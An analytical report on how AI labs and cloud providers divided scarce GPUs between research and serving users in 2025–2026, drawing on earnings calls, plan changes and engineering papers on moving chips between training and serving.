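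OpenAI closed the plan anyway, which is weak evidence that pausing research does not automatically free up capacity to serve users. OpenAI could have already given the chips to users and still not had enough, or used them for the smaller training runs it was doing in the meantime. The chips may not have been installed yet, since the largest run was only planned.

### The September pause

In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The public learned of the pause around 25 September. An Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dated the decision to 25 September, but OpenAI had probably stopped the work before it announced the pause.

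| Date in 2026 | Users | Research |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI raises Codex limits | Some reinforcement learning stops for two weeks |
| 10 September | The $200 plan closes to new customers | Some runs paused or slowed |
| 20 September | The plan is still closed | Training and evaluation of the most capable models stop |
| 25 September | Codex has an outage | The pause becomes public |
| 29 September | The plan reopens with about half the allowance | The pause continues |
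| 1 October | The plan stays open | Training resumes |
| October | OpenAI resets usage allowances, then ends the resets | Training continues |
| About 2 November | OpenAI cancels the cut in the $200 allowance | Training continues |

OpenAI does not appear to have said how it used the research chips during those eleven days, and no public source links the pause to capacity for users. The chips could have stood idle, run experiments on smaller models, helped to test the new safeguards or served customers. The pause covered only the most capable models, so the chips could all have moved to other research.

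OpenAI also had a practical reason to leave the chips where they were. It told the Associated Press that it would resume training "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards, so the staff managing the chips could not have known how long the pause would last. If they had moved a large cluster to serving users, they might have had to move it back within days. Some systems may also have been out of use while engineers made them more secure, as engineers had done after the August pause.

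### How much the pause could have given users

How much compute OpenAI freed is unknown, but Astra's training run gives an idea of the scale. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for the run, its largest ever. Suppose the pause freed 100,000 GPUs, each as fast as an H100, and that half of the fleet Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 was serving users. Moving all the freed GPUs to serving users would then have raised serving capacity by 11 or 12%. The Texas chips are probably faster than H100s, which would raise this figure, but OpenAI's fleet had also grown by September, which would lower it.

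An increase of that size could have let OpenAI loosen some limits, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from the ordinary arrival of new chips. At its 2025 pace of about 13% a month, the fleet would have grown by around 8% between 10 and 29 September, while the $200 plan was closed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have moved the chips quickly enough. Nvidia's Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, wrote that customers can reuse the same equipment for training, serving and reinforcement learning as demand changes. But Nvidia sells the equipment, and Harris did not say that OpenAI had done this during the pause. Friar wrote that OpenAI needs different things from its infrastructure when it trains a leading model than when it runs an agent that has to respond quickly. Both can be right, because a chip that can do either job may still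 sit in a cluster designed for only one.

### The $200 plan reopens

OpenAI reopened the plan while training was still paused. Keverenge gave the date as 30 September, based on a post by Sottiaux, but the 29 September version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* already listed the plan as available. New customers had been unable to buy it for 19 days, and training was paused for the last nine of them.

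Moving research chips to users could explain this result, but OpenAI also made the plan smaller. Sottiaux said the new allowance was worth roughly half as much as the old one at API prices. The same chips could therefore support about twice as many new subscribers, if everyone used the full allowance on the same model at the same API price. If the Plus allowance had not changed, the $200 plan now offered about as much use per dollar as Plus instead of twice as much, and OpenAI had removed the discount that made these subscribers so expensive to serve.

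OpenAI argued that customers would lose less than half, because it had just released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A dollar allowance buys more use of a cheaper model, and subscribers who switched from Astra to either one would probably need less computing capacity for the same work. Those who kept using Astra would have got about half as much done, unless its price had also fallen.

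OpenAI's annual developer conference, DevDay, could also explain the date. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the conference on 29 September and launched a $500 plan there. The company probably wanted all its plans on sale that day, regardless of how it was using its research chips.

The shortage appears to have eased by then. OpenAI did not bring back the five-hour usage limit for the $200 plan, so subscribers could use a whole week's allowance in one burst. A lab still short of chips at busy times would have had good reason to restore the limit.

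The $500 plan also included Ultrafast, a mode in which Astra writes up to eight times faster. Speeding up a model for one user generally reduces the number of people a group of GPUs can serve at once, which made Ultrafast an odd launch during a severe shortage. But it used up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the normal rate, so OpenAI may have decided to sell scarce capacity to the customers who would pay most.

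Borrowing chips from research would explain these signs, but new chips, cheaper models or smaller allowances would explain them equally well. To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how many chips were running Astra before, during and after the pause.

### The outage, the resets and the November reversal

Codex had an outage on 25 September, five days into the pause. This doesn't show that OpenAI was still using its research chips for research. Moving a large number of them to users would have made an outage from overload less likely, but a service can also fail for reasons unrelated to chips. During the image launch in 2025, for example, ChatGPT's databases and login systems nearly failed.

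The usage resets came in October, when the pause was ending or already over. A reset restores the allowance subscribers have used, which lets them put more load on the system before their normal renewal date. If OpenAI had been relying on chips borrowed from research, October was a bad time to offer resets, because researchers would have wanted those chips back. The end of the resets is somewhat more consistent with returning chips to research, but OpenAI could have ended a temporary benefit for unrelated reasons.

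OpenAI's reversal on the $200 plan's allowance over the next month makes that idea less convincing. At first, existing subscribers could keep the old, larger allowance until 29 October if they had held the plan at some point between 22 September and 10 a.m. Pacific time on 29 September. They were then to move to the smaller one, but OpenAI cancelled the cut at about the time it was due to take effect. According to the mid-November version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, last updated around 2 November, everyone on the $200 plan now had the larger allowance for Codex and for ChatGPT Work, its tool for office tasks. OpenAI had also doubled the Codex and ChatGPT Work allowances on the $100 and $500 plans.

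By then OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for about a month, yet its limits for subscribers were more generous in November than they had been during the pause. This suggests that the pause was not the main reason OpenAI could reopen the plan in September. If it had been, the limits should have tightened once research resumed. New capacity or more efficient serving must have more than made up for any chips that went back to research, and either could have been enough to reopen the plan without research chips.

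## Microsoft, Google and Chinese developers: the same choice in other settings

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies that also develop AI. Microsoft and Google use their data centres to run their own AI products and rent out capacity to other businesses. When chips are short, each company has to divide them among its researchers, its own products and its cloud customers. Both have said that cloud customers get lower priority, but they rank research differently.

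### Microsoft's order of priority

On 28 January 2026 Microsoft reported that revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. The company spent $37.5 billion on capital equipment that quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. On the earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said investors were worried because spending was growing faster than they had expected and Azure was growing perhaps a little slower.

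Amy Hood, the finance chief, replied that many of the new chips don't go to Azure's customers. According to Microsoft's transcript, she said the company first covers the growing use of its own Copilot assistants for office work and programming, then supplies research and product development, and Azure gets "the remainder". She said that if she had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, its growth "would have been over 40" percent.

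That remark gives a minimum for the growth Azure lost, but no maximum. Azure grew by 39% in dollars and 38% at constant exchange rates, and Hood didn't say which figure she had in mind. Azure therefore lost more than one percentage point of growth by the first measure, or more than two by the second, because Microsoft kept GPUs for itself. With those GPUs, Azure's growth could have been 41% or 50%.

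Microsoft first published Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for July to September, up 48% from a year earlier. If revenue rose at a steady rate over that year, Azure took in about $24.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and each percentage point of growth was worth around $180 million. The table converts this into GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price assumed earlier for OpenAI, assuming every chip was rented out for the whole quarter.

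| Azure's growth with all the new GPUs | Extra revenue in the quarter | GPUs needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | $0.4 billion | 64,000 |
| 45% | $1.1 billion | 193,000 |
| 50% | $2.0 billion | 355,000 |

Chips that arrived halfway through the quarter would have brought in half as much revenue, so Microsoft would have needed twice as many to earn the same amount. Hood's remark could refer to anywhere from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand GPUs. She also combined Microsoft's own products with its research and left out chips installed before July 2025, so nobody can work out research's share from her remark.

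An executive's statement on an earnings call is still firmer evidence than a post on X about melting GPUs. A listed American company can be liable if it misleads investors about something that matters to its share price. The same law can apply to social media posts, but statements on an earnings call also have to be consistent with the company's published accounts. Analysts can question them immediately and again on the next call three months later.

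Hood had a motive, though, for saying that Microsoft had missed 40% growth by choice. Microsoft's shares fell by more than 5% after hours that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026), and the headline suggests that investors were watching the 40% figure. Outsiders can't check Hood's claim because it rests on a hypothetical growth rate.

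But she had given much the same explanation on 29 October 2025, when analysts were congratulating her on an outstanding quarter, so she can't have invented it to excuse the January figures. She said then that Azure probably bore most of the revenue lost to the shortage, because Copilot and other products came first. According to Microsoft's transcript of the call, she also said that research teams and newly hired AI specialists had become a priority, and that this affected Azure directly.

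Hood was mainly describing how Microsoft divides new chips as they arrive. That is much easier than what OpenAI did for its image generator, because nobody has to give up chips they are already using. In January she mentioned moving existing capacity only once, when she said that Microsoft had used its fleet more efficiently, which let it reallocate some capacity to Azure customers and earn money from it within the quarter. The lag was therefore less than three months, but she didn't say whether it was days or weeks, or who had been using the capacity before.

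Hood reported something similar in July 2026, when Azure's growth had reached 43%. Microsoft said its engineers had got more work out of existing chips and got new ones running faster, and that customers quickly bought the extra capacity. By October growth was 48%, and Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) says the company had struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. The faster growth doesn't show that Microsoft had begun to favour cloud customers, since it was also installing more chips.

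### Google puts research first

Alphabet, Google's parent company, runs Search, YouTube, its cloud business and Google DeepMind on shared technical infrastructure. On an earnings call on 22 July 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google allocates its TPUs first to whatever it needs to compete in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He called this "the foundation for everything we do", according to CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). He also said that a lot of Google's compute was going into training its Gemini 4 model.

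Two accounts of how Google allocates computing power put research first but differ on who comes second. Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) puts Search and YouTube ahead of cloud customers. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary of the earnings call, puts Search, YouTube and Cloud together after AGI. Microsoft, by contrast, puts its Copilot products ahead of research. One likely reason is that Microsoft can build Copilot on OpenAI's models, while Google relies mostly on DeepMind's.

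Pichai also distinguished between two kinds of cloud customer. Google mainly uses its cloud chips to run its own models for businesses. For customers who want to rent chips directly, it is increasingly looking to put TPUs in the customers' own data centres or those of other companies, as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. It also uses outside capacity, such as SpaceX's, to serve large customers in the short term, although this costs more. These arrangements let Google take on some cloud customers without giving them chips that DeepMind wants.

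In October Pichai was more explicit, telling the Big Technology Podcast that Google was "forgoing short-term revenues" in its cloud business because DeepMind had first claim on computing power. He didn't say how much revenue Google was giving up, how much capacity research received or how many customers were affected, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). *谷歌CEO最新访谈* (龙, 2026), a Chinese report on the interview, quotes him as saying that Cloud gives up this revenue "at any given moment", so he was describing a standing policy rather than an emergency measure for one launch.

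Pichai's admission that Cloud was losing sales to research was also convenient for him. According to 龙, many investors thought Google had given up competing at the frontier and would do better to rent out its TPUs. Pichai could now assure them that Google was serious about its models and that the cloud business could have sold even more.

However, Pichai had already told investors in July that research came first, when the policy was harder to defend. Alphabet had just reported negative free cash flow for the first time since 2004, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*, meaning it had spent more cash than its business brought in. Renting out more chips would have improved cash flow, and customers evidently wanted them, since Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that cloud revenue had grown by 82% in a year.

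Google can't fix such a shortage quickly by spending more. At the start of 2026, it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. But Pichai said in October that Google's computing power at that point reflected decisions he made in 2024, and that the company plans two to three years ahead.

These statements give little detail about what Google does in the week of a launch. 龙 reported that Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn of 2026, processed 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 had in the same period. That is an average of almost 100 million tokens a second. Google does not appear to have said where it found the chips. Some of the chips that trained the model may have been free by then, or Google may already have been using them for the next one.

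Google sometimes rations its own users' access. In November 2025, around the time OpenAI cut the free allowance for Sora, Google lowered the free limit for its image generator Nano Banana Pro from three images a day to two, citing high demand. It didn't mention needing the computing power for research or cloud customers.

Google may find it harder to move chips between research and users. In April 2026 it announced separate TPUs for training and for serving, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Until then, Google had prioritized research mostly through how it allocated chips, but now it will also have to decide in advance how many of each kind to make.

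### What a cloud business changes

A company that rents out chips can meet a surge in demand for its own products by renting out fewer. If Copilot suddenly needs more capacity, Microsoft can offer less to new Azure customers without taking chips from its researchers or limiting Copilot users. OpenAI doesn't have this option because it has no such customers.

This kind of rationing is hard to see from outside. A business that asks a cloud provider for 10,000 GPUs and gets 6,000 may never mention it publicly, whereas thousands of people complain when usage limits drop on ChatGPT or Claude. The main visible effect is slower revenue growth, which is why Hood discussed the rationing only when asked about Azure's growth.

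Cloud providers also give up rental income when they keep chips for research. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs kept for researchers could otherwise bring in about $2.2 billion a year. OpenAI pays for its research chips too, but it doesn't have businesses waiting to rent them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in January 2026 that a new Copilot customer mattered as much as a new Azure one, and that they should also think of compute as research spending. He was asking them to accept lower cloud revenue in return for products and research that might earn more later.

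Microsoft can't freely take back chips it has already rented out. Hood said in January that customers had already contracted for many of the GPUs it was buying, in some cases for the chips' entire useful life. Cloud customers come last in her order of priority for unsold chips, but one with a signed contract probably has a stronger claim to its capacity than any of Microsoft's research teams. In a sudden shortage, Microsoft could divert new deliveries and whatever it had not yet sold, which may be a small part of the Azure fleet.

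Some of Microsoft's largest contracts are with AI labs. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of contracted business that Microsoft had yet to deliver at the end of 2025. Herrera reported that Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity, which works out to about $570 million a month.

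A supplier's decision can therefore cause a shortage at one of these labs. If Microsoft keeps more new GPUs for Copilot, or Google keeps more TPUs for DeepMind, a lab that needs extra capacity for a launch has less to rent. Pichai said a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity in 2027. Long contracts secure the capacity a lab has already reserved, but they don't cover the extra it needs when demand is twice what it planned for.

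Microsoft also has its own reasons to refuse a large order. In October 2026 Nadella said he did not consider a few quarters of growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" to be a business. He would still take big orders if "the pricing is right", according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), but otherwise preferred to wait for a broader range of customers. He can be selective while chips are scarce. A lab in a hurry may have to pay more, as Anthropic did when it rented from SpaceX.

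### DeepSeek and Zhipu limit sales

Two Chinese developers without a large cloud business responded to shortages much as OpenAI and Anthropic did. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app became very popular within days. Customers pay for DeepSeek's API in advance, and on 6 February the company stopped accepting new payments. It said its servers were short of resources and it wanted to avoid disrupting customers' businesses. Customers could still spend the money already in their accounts.

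DeepSeek started taking payments again on 25 February, after a 19-day pause, but warned that capacity would remain tight during the day. A day later it introduced discounts of up to 75% for off-peak use. Anthropic did something similar in March 2026, doubling allowances outside the busiest hours.

From 23 January 2026, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, cut the number of coding subscriptions it sold each day to a fifth of the previous level, after its GLM-4.7 model attracted more users than the company could serve well at busy times. Existing subscribers could still renew, much as OpenAI let current customers keep its $200 plan eight months later.

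Neither company mentioned research when it announced these limits, so the limits, like those at the American labs, don't show whether researchers kept their chips. Zhipu at least had research work it could have postponed, since final training runs accounted for only about an eighth of its spending on research and training compute. Adding chips was probably harder for both companies than for their American rivals, since US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy.

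## What it takes to turn training chips into serving chips

No lab in these episodes has said how long it took to move a block of chips from research to users. But engineers at Meta, Google, ByteDance and other companies have published times for most of the steps, and these suggest that a well-prepared lab could do the technical work in less than an hour. Most of these engineers were restarting training after a hardware failure or lending idle serving chips to research, but the steps are largely the same.

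### The decision

Training chips can become serving chips in almost no time if software makes the decision. Tencent trains less urgent models on GPUs that its WeChat services leave idle in quiet hours, according to *WeChat-YATT* (2025). When the services detect rising load, they request the GPUs back, and the training software tries to save its progress. If it can't finish in the time allowed, it abandons the progress and releases the GPUs anyway. In early 2025, DeepSeek used a daily schedule, serving users on all its machines by day and giving some of them to research and training at night, according to a copy of its overview that Atlas Cloud published.

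The idea of sharing servers between serving and training is older than ChatGPT. *Aryl* (2022) describes software that lent whole servers from serving to training and, when it had to take some back, chose those whose removal would interrupt the fewest jobs. A later version, Lyra, did the same. In most such systems, research borrows chips that belong to the serving side.

OpenAI's transfer of March 2025 went in the opposite direction, and people had to approve it. The company's routine reviews didn't help with that, since in 2024 it was reassessing its regular compute budget only once a quarter (Fortune, 2024).

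### Stopping or shrinking the job

A training run keeps its current state in the GPUs' memory, and that state is lost when another program takes over. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the state from which they can restart the run. Large runs save them regularly, so staff can stop at any moment and lose only the work done since the last one. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that after a failure, a run on 16,000 GPUs that saves every 30 minutes has to repeat 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours. Before a planned transfer, staff can save a fresh checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

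Stopping the whole run frees all its chips. A lab that needs only some of them would prefer to shrink the run, but this is harder because engineers divide a large model among many GPUs, and the right division depends on how many there are. The simplest method is to stop the run and restart it from a checkpoint with a new division. *LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took 127 seconds on just 32 GPUs. Loading the checkpoint took 55 seconds, and most of the rest was spent reconnecting the GPUs and warming them up.

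Their own system prepares the new division while the old one is still training, then sends the model's state directly from GPU to GPU, which was 14 to 23 times faster. It needs advance notice, which a lab planning a transfer can give. *DynaTrain* (2026) reports even shorter times of under 2 seconds for a model with 70 billion parameters and 4.36 seconds for one with 235 billion.

Meta has published times for much larger runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training divided among replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and work on their own share of the data. After each step, the replicas combine their results. If a GPU fails, only its replica drops out and the others keep training. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, a failure held up training for 3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes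 when the whole run had to restart.

Google did something similar when it trained Gemini 2.5. When a fault occurred, the run dropped the affected group of TPUs and continued at about 97% of its normal speed, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas the run would previously have waited 10 minutes or more for replacements. A lab could presumably use the same methods to remove healthy chips on purpose, though neither company describes doing this to serve users.

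Interruptions are already routine in large training runs. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance run on 4,864 GPUs that started from scratch 26 times within 21 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company holds less urgent code changes until the next failure to avoid an extra stop. A lab could also wait for a failure to transfer chips. At Meta's scale, one occurs about every 18 minutes, so the wait would be short.

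### Installing the software

The freed machines still have training software on them. Li and colleagues measured more than 28,000 training jobs at ByteDance during one week. A machine typically needed 20 to 40 seconds to load the main software package, then 100 to 300 seconds to install everything else and run health checks. Serving software needs similar preparation.

A lab can do much of this work in advance. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports a method that cut the full start-up time for six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. The method keeps part of the software running before anyone has chosen a model and reuses preparation that another server has already done.

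### Loading the model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, it loads in about 100 seconds.

Complete start-ups take longer than this calculation suggests. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. A model with 30 billion parameters took 107 seconds, of which 58 were spent on loading and the rest on starting the programs and preparing the GPUs to run the model efficiently. Doubling the loading speed would therefore have shortened the start-up by only about a quarter.

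A lab also has to load many copies of the model at once. A 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, which in practice means two servers with eight GPUs each. If the lab moved 20,000 GPUs, they would hold 1,250 copies, or 1,250 terabytes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster whose storage could supply 700 gigabytes a second but averaged only 151 during restarts. Loading all 1,250 copies would take half an hour at the higher speed and 2.3 hours at the lower one. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs presumably has faster storage than one of 504, but storage could still be the bottleneck.

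The lab can avoid this by copying the model from one group of GPUs to another. If each finished copy supplied another every 100 seconds, the number of copies would double every round, and 1,250 would be ready after 11 rounds, or about 18 minutes. The networks inside training clusters can be much faster than that. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that 260 gigabytes can cross from one machine to another in about 0.7 seconds, although collecting, converting and loading the parameters takes longer than sending them.

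Engineers have worked on updating model parameters faster for reinforcement learning, because the copies that generate text need new parameters after every training step. *TENT* (2026) describes updating trillion-parameter models across hundreds of GPUs in tens of seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending the parameters of a model that size from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in 1.3 seconds. In both cases the serving software was already running, so these times leave out much of the work of moving GPUs from research to serving.

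A third method is to keep the model in the GPU server's ordinary memory. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, does this to lend GPUs between models. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 373-gigabyte model was ready in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds, compared with 244 to 277 seconds when started from scratch. But the first handover took 80 to 108 seconds because the stored copy had to be created, and two models with their saved work occupied about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes of memory. A lab could keep its main serving model on research machines this way, but none appears to have said it does.

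### Testing the machines and sending them users

The lab then has to check that the machines work. In a Meta training run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers would have about six a day. A fault does less damage in serving than in training because it stops only one of the 1,250 copies of the model. Faults that produce wrong numbers without stopping the machine are more dangerous. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with such faults, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

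Ant Group's software accepts requests only when the model is fully restored. Other machines can copy a model's parameters only after the software has used them to generate text successfully. Shi and colleagues asked the 373-gigabyte model 100 maths questions, moving it out of GPU memory and back between questions. It got 95% right, compared with 97% and 98% in two runs without the moves. They considered the difference normal variation.

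Once the machines pass, the lab adds them to the list of machines that receive requests, probably starting with a small share of traffic. New machines have no stored conversations, so they have to process the earlier text again if a user continues an old conversation. In Ant Group's tests, this took half a second for 4,000 tokens but more than a minute for 128,000. A programmer in the middle of a long session would notice that delay, so the lab would do better to send new conversations to the new machines.

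| Step | Published time | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Drop part of a run, or restart all of it | 3 or 10 minutes | Meta's run on about 98,000 GPUs |
| Load the main software package | 20–40 seconds | ByteDance's training jobs |
| Install the rest and check the machines | 100–300 seconds | ByteDance's training jobs |
| Start the serving software and load the model | About 300 seconds | A model with over 400 billion parameters |

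These times add up to between 10 and 21 minutes. The total leaves out the decision, further testing and the extra time for loading many copies at once, which could add a few minutes to a couple of hours. It could also be shorter, because the freed machines can start installing software before the rest of the run has resumed. All the times come from companies that had already built and practised the process, and a lab that had to write the software during a launch would be much slower.

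### The return to training

To give the chips back, the lab first stops sending them new requests and lets users' answers finish, though it can interrupt work that isn't urgent. Ant Group's software can save unfinished requests and resume them later, and the two operations together take 5 to 7 seconds. The software stops accepting requests before it clears the GPU's memory, and if it has to cancel a request, it first puts the request back in the queue so that it can't get lost.

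Restarting the training run then takes minutes, and most of the delay comes from coordinating the machines. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, and connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step then took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. If the job had returned all its GPUs to Meta's general pool, getting them back could take another five minutes. Meta had already sped up the connection stage. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that this stage took over four minutes at 96,000 GPUs with standard software, and that Meta's version was up to 11 times faster.

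The number of GPUs is a poor guide to the total time, however. At ByteDance, a run on 11,520 GPUs restarted in under five minutes. Another run, on 384 machines, took 16 minutes because it had a much larger checkpoint and more data to prepare. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average. All the machines have to wait for the slowest one, and they can overload a shared system by using it at the same time. One ByteDance run on 2,016 GPUs failed to start because all its servers tried to download the same package at once.

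Meta's replicas avoid a full restart. A returning replica copies the current state of the model from the others while they continue training. It contributes nothing to the step it missed and then participates fully.

The lab may not get back exactly the chips it lent. If it lends 20,000 GPUs and gets back only 15,000, the training run needs a checkpoint that works with a different number of GPUs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that saved progress is useful only if the lab can restore it on the chips it has at that point. For this reason, Tencent designed its checkpoints to load on clusters of different sizes.

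### What a two-week loan costs

Suppose a lab takes 20,000 GPUs from a training run on 100,000 and uses them to serve users for 14 days. The run loses 20,000 × 14 × 24 = 6.72 million GPU-hours. At full size it uses 2.4 million a day, so the move delays it by 2.8 days if it can continue on the remaining 80,000 GPUs without other losses. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the lost hours are worth $16.8 million.

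The cost rises if the run can't shrink by exactly 20,000 chips. The second row of the table assumes that the run consists of eight equal replicas.

| What happens to the run | GPUs it loses | GPU-hours lost in 14 days | Days of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by exactly 20,000 | 20,000 | 6.72 million | 2.8 |
| It drops two of its eight replicas | 25,000 | 8.4 million | 3.5 |
| It can't shrink and has to stop | 100,000 | 33.6 million | 14 |

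In the last two cases, the lab could use the leftover GPUs for other research, so it wouldn't waste all the hours the training run lost. The run would still finish that much later.

Restarting wastes little computing time compared with a loan of this length. If all 100,000 GPUs stood idle for 10 minutes at the start and again at the end, the lab would lose about 33,000 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the loan. But that loss equals 20,000 GPUs working for an hour and 40 minutes, so it would be more than a quarter of the loan if the lab borrowed the chips only for a six-hour busy period.

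Speed matters a lot for even shorter loans. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to lightly used models on 1,100 GPUs and found that Ant Group could lend out at most about 38% of the GPU time if a model took five seconds to return, but less than 8% if it took four minutes. Half the gaps in use lasted about a minute or less, so a slow handover would have kept many users waiting. A few minutes make little difference for a product launch that keeps demand high for days.

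Assuming no other losses is optimistic. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that keeps the amount of data in each training step constant when the run changes size, so that training follows the same course. If the run loses GPUs, each remaining one has more work and may run out of memory. Meta let the amount of data vary and found no significant effect on the finished model, but it extrapolated this from tests on 256 GPUs that simulated recovery from failures. A run that loses a fifth of its chips for two weeks could behave differently.

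### Why small experiments are easier to interrupt

The lab could instead pause 200 experiments that use 100 GPUs each. It would still lose 6.72 million GPU-hours, but it wouldn't have to shrink anything, and the other experiments would continue at full speed. It could also stop only as many as it needed, starting with the least promising. Some might be about to finish, in which case the lab could delay the next ones in the queue.

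Saving and restarting a small job is also simpler. *CRIUgpu* (2025) reports that saving the complete state of a training job on one H100 took 77 seconds, with no special preparation in the training program. Small jobs at ByteDance also started faster than jobs on more than 100 GPUs, which typically took six or seven minutes to start and sometimes 15 or more.

Pausing experiments for two weeks can still hurt research more than briefly delaying a large run, because the researchers may have nothing else to work with. A lab in the middle of its main training run also might not have 20,000 GPUs running small experiments that it could stop. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes clusters in which a few huge jobs hold most of the resources.

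Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest large job to adjust, because so much of it resembles serving. *ROSE* (2026) runs this part of the training on GPUs that are serving users at the same time. When the number of user requests doubled in one test, generating the training material took 15% longer. Users also waited longer for answers to start, with the 99th-percentile wait rising from 338 to 459 milliseconds.

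### What slows real transfers

The published times assume that the lab can use the chips for either purpose. The most common obstacle is probably a training run that can't continue on fewer chips. Liu and colleagues note that many training systems can add or remove whole copies of the model but can't change how each copy is divided among GPUs. If a run can't shrink, a lab that needs only a few thousand chips has to stop the whole run, wait for it to end or look for chips elsewhere.

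Chips can also be in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that training a leading model depends on reliable networks that move data quickly between GPUs. At Meta, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so the company keeps each replica in one building. Serving depends much less on fast connections between GPUs, which is why Colossus 1 could suit Anthropic. Moving chips back to training is harder, because the run needs them in the right building and can't use the same number elsewhere.

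The chips may also be the wrong type. Brockman told Key Context that OpenAI uses other companies' chips alongside Nvidia's, depending on the work. A model prepared for one type generally needs different software on another, and it may need more chips if each has less memory. The lab can prepare for this, but testing a model on a new type of chip during launch week would take much longer than loading a model.

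A contract could prevent a lab from moving capacity between training and serving even when the chips are identical, for example if a cloud company uses some of them to run the lab's models for the cloud company's own customers. Returning borrowed chips can also become a contractual problem if the lab has them for two weeks but sells their capacity to API customers for a year. The labs don't appear to have published terms that restrict rented chips to training or serving, so it is unclear how often contracts prevent these transfers.

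Security can slow a transfer in either direction. Research machines may contain unreleased models and training data, while serving machines process customers' data and accept requests from the public. To move machines between the two, a lab has to erase them, change who can use them and check their network connections. No lab has published how long this takes. In August 2026, research jobs at OpenAI had to wait for more secure systems, which suggests that the process can be slow.

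If another company owns the chips, the two companies also have to agree on a price and set up access for the new users. The month that Anthropic and SpaceX planned for the handover of Colossus 1 therefore doesn't show how fast a lab can move its own chips. Within one lab, staff still have to agree which projects will lose compute and who can demand it back. If they leave the return to the next monthly or quarterly review, researchers could wait weeks for chips that engineers could have returned in an hour.
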